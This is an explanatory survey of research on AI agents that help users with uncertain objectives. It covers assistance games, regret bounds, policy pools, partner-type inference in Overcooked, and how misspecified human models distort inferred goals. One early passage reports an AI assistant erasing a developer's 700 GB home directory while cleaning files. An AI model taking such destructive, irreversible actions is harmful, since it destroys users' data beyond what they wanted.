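# Building and testing AI agents that help people whose objectives are uncertain

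## The problem of helping someone whose objective is unknown

An AI agent, a program or robot that chooses its own actions, often has to help a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. For example, a household robot gets a short command, an AI partner in a video game sees only where the human player is heading, and a language model with access to a computer gets a sentence or two of text. Researchers study how such an agent can infer the person's objective, how it should act and when it should ask questions while it is still uncertain, and how developers can train and test it before strangers depend on it.

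Designers of AI systems usually give the machine a known objective, written as a goal or a scoring rule, and the machine looks for the actions that serve it best. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model and argues that it breaks down outside artificial settings such as chess, because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes instead a machine that pursues the person's objective, starts out uncertain what that objective is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it.

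### The shared folder

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the shared folder". The instruction could mean that the user wants duplicate files deleted (objective A) or wants every file kept and put in order (objective B).

An agent that guesses a user's objective wrongly can do serious harm. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported that an AI assistant erased 700 gigabytes while trying to clear digital junk from a developer's computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* appears to describe the same incident and mentions a "fatal variable collision", a programming fault. The case therefore shows how much damage a bad deletion can do, but it is only weak evidence of what happens when an agent misunderstands what a user wants.

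Four terms let us describe the folder example mathematically. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here which files the folder holds and where they are. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as deleting a spare copy or moving it to a subfolder. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance ("delete with probability one half"). The *reward* is a number that scores each step by the user's standard. Deleting a duplicate might earn 1 point under objective A and 0 under objective B.

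The *discount factor* (γ) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point on the first step counts in full, a point on the second counts 0.99, and a point on the third counts 0.9801. One point on every step forever gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

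This model represents what the user wants as a parameter, θ, in the reward function. In the folder example, θ has two possible values. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) also lets θ determine the user's behaviour, and calls a value of θ the user's *type*. A type-A user wants duplicates gone and tends to delete them when working in the folder, while a type-B user tends to sort and keep files. Because the user's actions also change the folder, the agent faces a different MDP for each type, with different rewards and transition probabilities.

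### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a hidden-goal MDP, a model in which an assistant sees a user's actions but not the goal behind them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a two-player game, which researchers now call an *assistance game*.

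In that formulation, the two players are the person and the agent. The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a, a′; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a, the agent's action a′ and θ. The agent does not observe this reward; its policy takes only the history of states and actions as input. Because the two players share the reward, the agent has a reason to learn what the person wants and the person has a reason to teach it, even though no rule requires either.

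The agent's current probabilities over the possible values of θ are its *belief*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the agent can discard the rest of the history. The game then reduces to a decision problem for a single actor with part of the state hidden. A folder with 1,000 possible arrangements and two possible objectives becomes a problem with 2,000 hidden states. Real problems can be much larger. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a house-building game in Minecraft where θ is the house the player has in mind, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses.

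Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with habits that the agent must predict. If the person is instead a player, they can choose actions that show the agent what they want, even when other actions would be better in isolation. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, a person who acts as though alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely can infer only that staples are worth more than paperclips, so it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. One paperclip and one staple would have been worth 0.02 less than two staples, but a robot able to interpret that choice as near-indifference would then have made 50 of each, worth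 50.

The shared-folder example fits the same definition if messages count as actions, so the request "Clean up the shared folder" is the user's first action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to language-model agents in this way. The state includes the conversation so far, θ is a description in ordinary language, and the reward subtracts the burden on the user of reading a question, writing an answer or putting up with a wrong action.

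The basic game has only one person, but several people may use a shared folder. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people whose payoffs differ, and who may therefore have reason to mislead the agent about their preferences.

Two more definitions supply the yardstick. The agent's *best response* to a user is the policy that earns the most reward with that particular user, type known. (Laidlaw and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the best reply to a model of how people act under any of the possible objectives.) *Regret* is the reward an agent loses by comparison with one that knew the objective from the start:

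regret of policy π with user θ = J(best response to θ; θ) − J(π; θ)

where J is the expected discounted sum of rewards. An agent is *robust* if it performs acceptably with every user it may plausibly meet, so its largest regret across users matters as well as its average.

Papers measure performance against different benchmarks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the person's preference to change from round to round and measures "assistance regret" against the best pair of rules, in hindsight, that the person and assistant could have followed. The assistant in that ideal pair still sees only the person's actions, so the measure counts reward lost through poor signalling but not reward lost because the assistant lacked information that no signal could have carried.

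### Objectives the agent considers and objectives it does not

An agent that has both A and B on its list can learn which type the user is by watching. Suppose a type-A user who finds a spare copy deletes it 80% of the time, and a type-B user does so 10% of the time. The agent starts with even odds and sees one deletion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the probability of A as 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. A second deletion raises it to 98%.

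Now suppose the user wants duplicates deleted, except for copies that colleagues' documents link to. The developers never thought of this objective, which we can call C, so the agent gives it a starting probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can raise it above zero. As the agent sees this user delete most duplicates, it becomes nearly certain of A and deletes the linked copies as well. This is *misspecification*, which means that the agent's model excludes the truth.

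An agent can infer the wrong objective even when the right one is on its list, because its *human model*, the assumption about how a person with a given objective acts, may not cover what the person does. For example, a type-B user who copies each file to an archive drive and then removes the original produces a long run of deletions. The agent's human model doesn't account for this habit, so the agent concludes that the user's objective is A.

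Theoretical guarantees mostly cover cases where the objective is unknown but is among the candidates the agent considers. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the agent knows the form of the reward function and of the user's influence on the state, and lacks only the value of θ. Russell notes that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people under assumptions about which rewards the robot's starting probabilities cover. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately build some error into their experiments by giving the assistant an internal model of the user that differs from the program playing the user.

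### Before and after release

Developers can measure reward while they are building the agent. They can recruit testers, assign each one an objective, let the agent work on sample folders and score every step. After release they no longer get these scores, because users do not grade each file operation, and asking them to would undo much of the benefit of having help. Ghosh and colleagues include this difference in their formulation of the problem. During development, the agent interacts with a limited set of user types and observes both their actions and the rewards. Once deployed, it meets a user of unknown type and observes only that user's actions. They explain that reward information is often difficult, expensive or disruptive to supply while a system is in use.

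The split rules out the most familiar remedy, reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trying actions and keeping those that score well. The agent receives no scores, so it can learn about a new user only from what that user does.

This restriction does not apply in the setting Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, where the assistant sees the reward for the action it took in each round, but not the rewards other actions would have produced. In the folder example, the user would have to give a verdict after every file. Their guarantees may apply to products that collect such verdicts, but are less relevant to an agent that works unattended.

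### Why one fixed policy fails

A single policy that suits everyone tolerably well would let developers avoid inferring each user's objective, but it sacrifices some reward, as a simplified folder example shows. At each step, a new pair of identical files appears, and the agent either deletes the spare or keeps it. A type-A user receives a reward of 1 for each deletion and 0 for each file kept, while a type-B user's rewards are the reverse. With γ = 0.99, the best policy for either type earns a total discounted reward of 100.

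A fixed policy that deletes with probability p earns 100p from the type-A user and 100(1 − p) from the type-B user. Raising one score lowers the other, so the worst-case score is highest at p = 0.5, where the agent earns 50 from each user. An agent that learns the user's type by watching for one step can limit its loss to the one point for that step.

| Policy | Reward with type A | Reward with type B | Largest regret |
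|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always keep | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learn the type after one step | at least 99 | at least 99 | at most 1 |

Russell points out that if no further evidence about the objective can ever arrive, an agent may as well average the candidate objectives and pursue the average. At even odds, every action in the stripped-down folder is then worth half a point, and every policy has an expected total of 50. Once the agent can watch the user, averaging loses close to half of the points it could score.

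In work that first appeared in 2019, Ghosh and colleagues prove, by constructing an example, that a fixed policy can have arbitrarily large regret even when it is chosen to make its largest regret over all user types as small as possible.

The theorem's "arbitrarily large" regret refers to a family of problems, because regret is bounded in any one problem with bounded rewards and a given discount factor. Varying γ in the folder example gives such a family. The 50:50 policy has a regret of 1/(2(1 − γ)), which is 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. The share of reward lost is one half at every γ, but it grows with the number of types. With ten types who each reward a different one of ten actions, the best fixed mixture earns 10 of a possible 100 from each at γ = 0.99.

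The theorem covers "fixed" policies, which choose actions from the current state alone and remember nothing. If the folder contained a log of the user's past deletions, the log would be part of the state and a fixed policy could respond to it. Fern and colleagues require the assistant's policy to depend on the whole history of states and actions, since any part of it may be evidence about the goal. The remedy that Ghosh and colleagues propose also uses memory, because the agent keeps an estimate of the user's type and revises it as it watches.

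Learning the type in a single step is optimistic. An agent that needs ten steps, and guesses wrong on all of them, loses about 9.6 points, still far less than 50. Learning is harder when an action fits both objectives. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses this case for a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes, and its formula also applies to the folder. Suppose a type-B user would only start by sorting files, while a type-A user would be equally willing to start by sorting or deleting. The agent initially gives B a probability b. If it assumes that the user acts as though alone, seeing the user sort can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). From a start of 25% that is 40%, so the agent still favours deletion even though the user did what a type-B user would do. In the block task, a robot that initially gives the true shape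 a probability below one-third can end up building the other shape whatever the person does.

The figure of 1 point also depends on mistakes doing little harm. In the table, a wrong deletion loses one point and the next step starts afresh. If a wrong deletion instead lost a type-B user 1,000 points because no backup existed, an agent that kept the first spare copy and watched what the user did would still lose at most 1 point, while one that started by deleting could lose 1,000 before it had learned anything.

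## Preparing for different types of user

An agent can adapt to a user more easily if its developers have already prepared for users like that one. For example, they might write one policy for people who want duplicates deleted and another for people who want every file kept. After release, the agent only has to find out which kind of person it is working with. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a procedure and proves a limit on how much reward an agent using it can lose.

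### Storing many policies or training one network

During training, the developers choose a limited set of user types and compute the agent's best response to each. After release, the agent repeatedly observes the state, estimates the user's type from all the user actions it has recorded, chooses an action that suits the estimate, and records the user's next action.

Types can vary continuously. In the folder example, θ could be a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for how much the user likes having duplicates removed and one for how much they like having files moved into subfolders. A user at (0.62, −0.31) is unlikely to be among the types the developers chose, so the agent needs a rule for types between the chosen ones.

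Ghosh and colleagues offer two such rules. *AdaptPool* keeps a list of best-response policies and uses the one whose type is nearest to the current estimate. If the developers prepared for types at steps of 0.25, the agent would treat this user as (0.5, −0.25). The agent switches policies when the estimate moves closer to another type on the list.

*AdaptDQN* replaces the list with one neural network that takes the estimated type and the state as inputs. For each action, the network outputs a Q-value, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest value. To train the network, the developers repeatedly draw a training type at random, compute the best response and its Q-values, and adjust the network to reproduce those values. The trained network can take (0.62, −0.31)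 directly as input.

AdaptDQN saves storage, but developers must still solve the problem for every training type, because the network is trained to copy those solutions. It also lacks AdaptPool's guarantee, since the theory doesn't limit the network's errors for user types that fall between the training types.

Both versions act on a single best guess. An agent that does this behaves the same way whether it is 51% or 99% sure that the user wants duplicates deleted. According to Ghosh and colleagues, separating estimation from action makes the procedure simple enough to analyse. Fern and colleagues' assistant instead takes into account the probability it assigns to each possible objective.

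### How much a near miss can cost

Suppose the agent uses the best response to a type that is close to the user's real type but not identical. Ghosh and colleagues prove that its regret is at most

εα·r_max/(1 − γ) + I·√(2βε)·r_max/(1 − γ)²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the distance between the user's true type and the type whose policy the agent is using. For AdaptPool, it is the error in the agent's estimate plus the largest possible gap between an estimate and the nearest stored type.
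- r_max is the largest reward available on one step, so r_max/(1 − γ) is the most that any policy can earn.
- α limits how quickly rewards change with type. If α = 1, two users whose types are 0.01 apart never disagree about the value of an action by more than 1% of r_max.
- β limits how quickly behaviour changes with type. It caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the actions of two nearby types.
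- I is the user's influence, meaning how much the user's choice of action can alter the probabilities of the next state. If the user's actions have no effect on the state, I is zero and the second term vanishes.

The first term covers reward lost because the agent pursues wishes slightly different from the user's. The second covers reward lost because the agent plans around slightly wrong predictions of the user's behaviour. An error in predicting the next state affects every later state, so 1 − γ is squared in the second term.

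Suppose r_max = 1, α = 1, β = 0.5, I = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, which is a very close match. At γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 1, so the agent loses at most 1.1 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, the first term is 1 and the second is 100, so the bound is 101, which is uninformative because no policy could lose more than 100. Ghosh and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their experiment.

A closer match reduces the second term slowly, because the term depends on the square root of ε. At γ = 0.99, ε would have to be one millionth to bring the term down to 1. Even if the agent estimated types perfectly, it would need about two trillion policies for a grid that fine over two parameters.

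The theorem is therefore more useful as a qualitative result than for its numbers. It shows that regret falls smoothly to zero as the match improves, provided that rewards and behaviour change smoothly with type. This condition fails if a tiny difference in θ separates users who barely mind a wrong deletion from users for whom it is a disaster. In that case, α is enormous and a near match does not protect users.

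### The cost of covering every type

With steps of 0.25 between −1 and 1, each parameter has nine possible values, so two parameters need 9² = 81 policies and six need 9⁶ = 531,441. The maximum distance from a user to the nearest stored type also grows, from 0.18 with two parameters to 0.31 with six. Reducing it to 0.18 with six parameters would take 15 values per parameter, or more than 11 million policies.

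Many of these policies would be duplicates, however. A user who values deletion at 0.3 and a user who values it at 0.9 may both be best served by an agent that deletes every spare copy. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) propose covering the distinct best responses instead of the types. They define a coverage set as a collection of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. The set is minimal if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In one of their games, two players on a grid score by arriving at the same corner at the same time. Four policies, one for each corner, are enough no matter how many kinds of partner exist.

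Finding a minimum coverage set is hard when nobody knows the distinct responses in advance. Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, trains a chosen number of simulated partners together with a response to each. It requires each matched pair to score higher than any mismatched pair that includes the same partner or the same response.

L-BRDiv was tested on four small two-player games. In a game with three actions, it found all three distinct responses, while two earlier methods found only two. In one version of the corner game, players could earn 8 or 10 points for meeting at the same corner and 6 points at certain pairs of different corners. Only L-BRDiv found all four responses in this version. The earlier methods look for partners who do badly with each other's teammates, and the 6 points made some useful partners look redundant. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting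 objects, however, L-BRDiv found only four or five.

Coverage was incomplete even in such a small game, so developers of a realistic system probably could not be sure they had found every important response. The tests also let the agent observe the reward at the end of each round, which Ghosh and colleagues rule out. That reward was the agent's only source of information about its partner in these games, so Rahman and colleagues used a learning method that takes it into account.

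Language-model developers face a similar choice between storing several policies and conditioning one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) describes PALM, an algorithm that builds a small portfolio of models. PALM represents a user's preference as a set of weights on fixed reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for brevity. It ensures that, for every set of weights, at least one model in the portfolio is close to the best available. Developers can use fewer models if they accept a looser approximation. They still have to find out which model suits a particular user.

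*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies a single language model that takes the preference weights as an input, much as AdaptDQN takes the estimated type. It proves that a model within some margin of the best result for every preference is also within that margin of the best possible worst-case result. It also gives an example in which training for average performance and training for the worst case select different policies. Developers who sample training users at random may therefore produce an agent that does well on average but badly for an unusual user.

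### The fruit-gathering experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested AdaptPool and AdaptDQN in a game on a 5×5 grid, where the agent helps a simulated user gather fruit. Two kinds of fruit sit in fixed cells and never run out. The two parameters in θ are the values the user places on the two fruits, each between −1 and 1. On each step, a player moves one cell or stays put, and one action in five sends the player in a random direction. The agent loses 5 points whenever it shares a cell with the user and 2 whenever it is directly beside the user.

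The simulated user moves toward the more rewarding cells, with some randomness, and ignores the agent. The agent initially estimates the reward for both fruits as zero. After each 500-step episode, it revises these estimates using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers the rewards that would explain a person's actions.

The researchers tested 441 user types, spaced 0.1 apart, and averaged ten runs for each. They compared the adaptive agents with three baselines:

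- an agent that picked a type at random and used the best response to it;
- the fixed policy with the smallest worst-case regret;
- the fixed policy with the best average result.

AdaptPool and AdaptDQN both had much lower worst-case regret than all three baselines. A fine pool, with a stored type within 0.25 of every possible user, did better than a coarse pool with a stored type within 1.

Both fixed policies led to similar behaviour, in which the agent avoided collisions but also avoided all the fruit. This is the best response to a user who likes one fruit and dislikes the other, presumably because the user is already collecting the good fruit and the agent would only get in the way. With a user who likes both kinds, the same behaviour is safe but doesn't help the user.

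For some users, the agent's estimate of θ was still far from the truth at the end of the experiment, because different values of θ can lead to the same behaviour. The adaptive agents did better than the fixed ones even in these cases. Ghosh and colleagues found that the estimated and true types often behaved almost identically, so the agent could predict the user's movements well enough. The theorem can't explain this success, because it measures a match by the distance between the two values of θ.

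The experiment favoured the agent in several ways. The researchers' maps show performance for each user type after 1,000 episodes with the same user, or 500,000 steps. At one step per second, that is almost six days without a break. As in the theory, the agent lacked only the value of θ, and its inference method assumed the same kind of noisy, reward-seeking behaviour that the researchers had programmed into the simulated users.

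The simulated users also never changed or reacted to the agent, whereas real people do both. Someone who notices that an agent has started deleting duplicates will probably stop deleting them by hand, and the agent then loses the evidence it was relying on. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not directly cover users whose behaviour changes, but they expect some robustness because the agent keeps updating its estimate.

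### Learning the types from data

In the fruit game, the researchers knew in advance which two numbers distinguished one user from another. For most tasks, nobody knows in advance what distinguishes users, so later work starts with recordings or simulations of many partners and uses an algorithm to sort the partners into types.

Much of this work uses versions of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes. Both players have the same goal, to deliver as many dishes as possible, and the agent doesn't have to infer it. Types of partner therefore differ only in how they play, which makes the problem narrower than the one Ghosh and colleagues set.

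In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) group simulated partners, treating two pairs of players as similar if they score almost as well after exchanging members. The algorithm then trains one best-response policy for each group. During a game, the agent predicts what its partner is trying to do, such as fetch an onion or deliver a dish, and selects the policy for the group whose predictions best fit the partner's behavior.

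Their simplest experiment shows why training a single agent with many partners may not make it adaptive. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four actions, and the other player must guess the number. Each pair has its own code, so averaging the codes doesn't help. The correct number appears after every round, so a good guesser could learn the code over the game's 16 rounds. When the pool of training partners was small, a single agent trained with all of them did about as well as the method with specialised responses. As the pool grew, the single agent settled on a fixed compromise and did worse than that method.

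In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues' agent, which selects among specialised policies, matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. When the researchers increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in the hardest kitchen, both agents improved, but the one that selects among policies improved more. All the partners were simulated, and the work includes no theoretical guarantee.

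Results from Overcooked also need some caution, because *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that the original game is not a meaningful test of coordination with unfamiliar partners. The paper also warned about methods that researchers had evaluated only in that game.

### Following a partner who changes strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, published in November 2025, introduces an agent called TALENTS that learns types of partner from data and can follow a partner who switches between them. The researchers made Overcooked harder by adding a second recipe, a third cooking station and time limits on orders.

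TALENTS learns its types from 500 to 700 recorded games played by simulated players. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses 50 steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers and learns to predict the player's next 50 actions from those numbers and the current state. Players with similar strategies get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then divides the players into types and sets the number of types, which was 11 in one kitchen.

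The researchers then train a single cooperating agent that takes the partner's type as an input, as AdaptDQN does. The autoencoder supplies the training partners by generating the actions of a typical member of each cluster.

During a game, each cluster predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS gives every cluster a weight, lowers the weights of clusters that predict badly, and acts on the cluster with the highest weight. After each step, it also takes 40% of the total weight and shares it equally among all the clusters. This method, called *fixed share*, stops any cluster's weight from falling close to zero.

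A simplified example with two clusters shows the effect of sharing. Suppose the partner follows strategy A for 100 steps, and cluster A gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.8 while cluster B gives it 0.4. With TALENTS's learning rate of 0.2 and no sharing, the odds in favour of A reach about a million to one. If the partner then switches to strategy B, with the two probabilities reversed, the agent needs another 100 steps to bring the two weights level. With sharing, the weight on A never rises above about 55%, and the weight on B overtakes it two steps after the switch. But two uncharacteristic actions can also give the wrong cluster the higher weight.

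When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half. An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies* (2025), attributes the failure to a bias towards the first partner that had become too strong to reverse.

Fixed share has a guarantee on *tracking regret*, which compares the agent's prediction errors with those of the best sequence of clusters that changes only a limited number of times. The paper infers that, with a completely new partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. The guarantee doesn't support so strong a claim, because it limits only the errors in predicting the partner's actions and doesn't cover how many points the agent earns. It also assumes the best possible sharing rate, which would be about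 1 in 2,400 for a partner who changes once in a game of 2,400 steps. TALENTS uses a rate of 0.4.

The researchers tested TALENTS with 12 simulated partners that were not used in its training. They compared it with GAMMA, which also generates its training partners but does not sort them into types, and with a single best response to the whole training population. The table gives mean scores for agents trained on a population of players with varied preferences, such as for washing plates or chopping ingredients.

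| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS had a large lead in the Open kitchen, but its lead over the single best response in the Ring kitchen was smaller than the standard error. It lost to the single best response in Forced Coordination, where the players must divide the work in a set way. The researchers suspect that training with many unhelpful partners left TALENTS with too few successful deliveries to learn from. The test partners also came from the same kind of population as the training partners, so these scores show little about how TALENTS would handle a very different strategy.

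The number of types mattered too. In a separate test, TALENTS scored 866 when it grouped partners into the 11 clusters its algorithm had chosen, but only 651 with a single cluster and 649 with 16.

The researchers then recruited 119 people online. Each person was assigned one of three kitchens and played a four-minute round with each of the three agents, in random order. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed. Teams with TALENTS, which had learned only from simulated players, scored higher than teams with either of the other agents (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003 for the overall difference). Participants also rated TALENTS above the single best response for fluency (F(2, 122) = 4.31, p = 0.02) and trust (F(2, 122) = 3.23, p = 0.04). The researchers write that TALENTS significantly outperformed GAMMA on ratings too, but their detailed comparisons for fluency and trust are only with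 the single best response.

These results come from fewer than 119 people, because the researchers excluded inactive players and survey answers from people who failed a trap question. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of ratings.

TALENTS can adapt only to people who play somewhat like the simulated players it learned from, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Real people may vary much more than those players do. *From Following to Leading* (Li, 2026), a thesis that includes the work on TALENTS, also presents ChefBench, an extended version of Overcooked that brings out a far wider range of strategies than earlier versions. On ChefBench, human teams outperformed teams of AI agents by a substantial margin.

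## Inferring the objective from behaviour, and what a wrong human model does

To choose the right policy for a user, an agent must infer what the user wants from what the user does. Ghosh and colleagues programmed their simulated users to behave as the agent's inference method assumed. Real users aren't programmed to fit the agent's assumptions, so its model of them is always wrong to some degree. Some errors fade as the agent observes more of the user's behaviour, but others can leave it confident of the opposite of the truth.

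### The noisy-rational model

Most inference methods assume that people tend to choose what serves them best but sometimes choose something else. The usual formula, the *Boltzmann* or noisy-rational model, is

P(action | θ) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

An action's value is its Q-value for a person with objective θ. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

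Suppose a type-A user values deleting a spare copy from the shared folder 1 more than keeping it, and a type-B user values deleting it 1 less. With β = 1, a type-A user deletes the copy with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and a type-B user with probability 1/(e + 1), or 27%. Each deletion therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, or about 2.72. An agent that starts with even odds gives A a probability of 73% after one deletion, 88% after two and 95% after three.

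If the agent wrongly assumes β = 5, it expects people to make almost no mistakes. One deletion then multiplies the odds of A by e⁵, or about 148, and the agent becomes 99.3% sure of A, even though a type-B user makes that deletion 27% of the time.

More evidence mostly corrects this error, because a type-B user still tends to keep more files than they delete. The chance that such a user has deleted more files than they have kept falls from 27% after one action to 18% after three and about 3% after ten. The danger is in the first few steps, when an overconfident agent may do something it cannot undo.

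Even an agent with the right human model may have to watch someone for a long time to infer their objective. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a Boltzmann observer that knows exactly how the characters it watches move. The observer named the right destination only 34.8% of the time after seeing half the path, and 67.7% after seeing 90% of it. Presumably the early steps towards one destination are often early steps towards several others.

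An agent can also use information beyond the action itself, such as its timing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) builds a model that infers a person's goal from when they step in to correct a robot, and combines it with a model based on where they move the robot.

### Objectives that behaviour cannot separate

Some objectives lead to identical behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart however long they watch. For example, suppose we give each state of the folder a score, Φ, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to any reward function at every step. If a tidy folder scores 10 and an untidy one scores 0, the user now gets a bonus for tidying the folder, a small penalty for each step it stays tidy and a large penalty when it becomes untidy again. Over time, these changes add −Φ(starting state) to the discounted total whatever anyone does, so the user has no reason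 to act differently. This change to the reward is called *potential shaping*.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other: potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes are the only changes that leave a Boltzmann person's behaviour the same. So if the human model is right, an agent with enough data can choose any reward function that fits, because they all rank policies correctly.

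That holds only while the situation stays the same. Suppose 90% of deleted files go to a recycle bin and the other 10% are permanently lost. One user dislikes every deletion and loses 1 point each time. Another doesn't mind recoverable deletions but loses 10 points when a file is permanently lost. Both lose an average of 1 point per deletion, so they behave alike. If the company then removes the recycle bin, the second user loses 10 points per deletion, while the first still loses 1. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard human models can guarantee a correct ranking of policies once the transition probabilities or the discount factor changes.

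The scale of a person's preferences is also hard to recover. A user with β = 3 who values a deletion at 0.3 behaves exactly like a user with β = 1 who values it at 0.9. The difference doesn't affect which policy is best for the folder, but it matters when the agent weighs the user's preference against something else, such as the trouble of answering a question.

Learning the human model from the same data does not solve the problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's reward function and how they choose actions from the same behaviour. For example, a user who deletes a file may want it gone, or may want to keep it but be bad at acting on that preference.

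### Can a small error do great harm?

If agents always have somewhat wrong human models, developers need to know whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the agent assumes, and the error in the inferred objective by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

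The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push a joystick. For any assumed human model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose objective the agent gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate objectives. Each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the result does not depend on an unlucky sample.

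Hong and colleagues illustrate the proof with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The agent sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and the person picked 1 because they enormously overrate a tiny range of numbers around it. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from what the agent's model predicts.

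Such a person is very unlikely to exist, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions the agent happened to record. Hong and colleagues make this point and rule such people out by assuming *strong log-concavity*. This requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an increase in a reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

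Under this assumption, the average squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the agent's model

where the average covers the states the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

In the folder example, this limit is useful when the agent's assumed β is close to the true value, but not when it is far off. Let θ, which lies between −1 and 1, be how much a user prefers deleting a copy to keeping it, and suppose the true values are θ = 1 and β = 1. Given plenty of data, an agent that assumes β = 1.1 will settle on θ = 0.91. The theorem limits its error to about 0.10, close to the actual 0.09. An agent that assumes β = 5 will settle on θ = 0.2. The theorem then limits the squared error to about 9.3, which is uninformative because the squared error can never exceed 4.

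Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. They don't show how often real behaviour meets the condition.

They looked for sudden jumps in the error and found none. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and three in ten of the person's moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of going astray and headed for the goal too readily. Others cared too little about the future and stopped at the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal rose gradually as the person's behaviour moved away from the agent's model. They saw the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent inferred the position of a landing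 pad by watching a simulated pilot who misjudged the engine's power or was still learning to fly.

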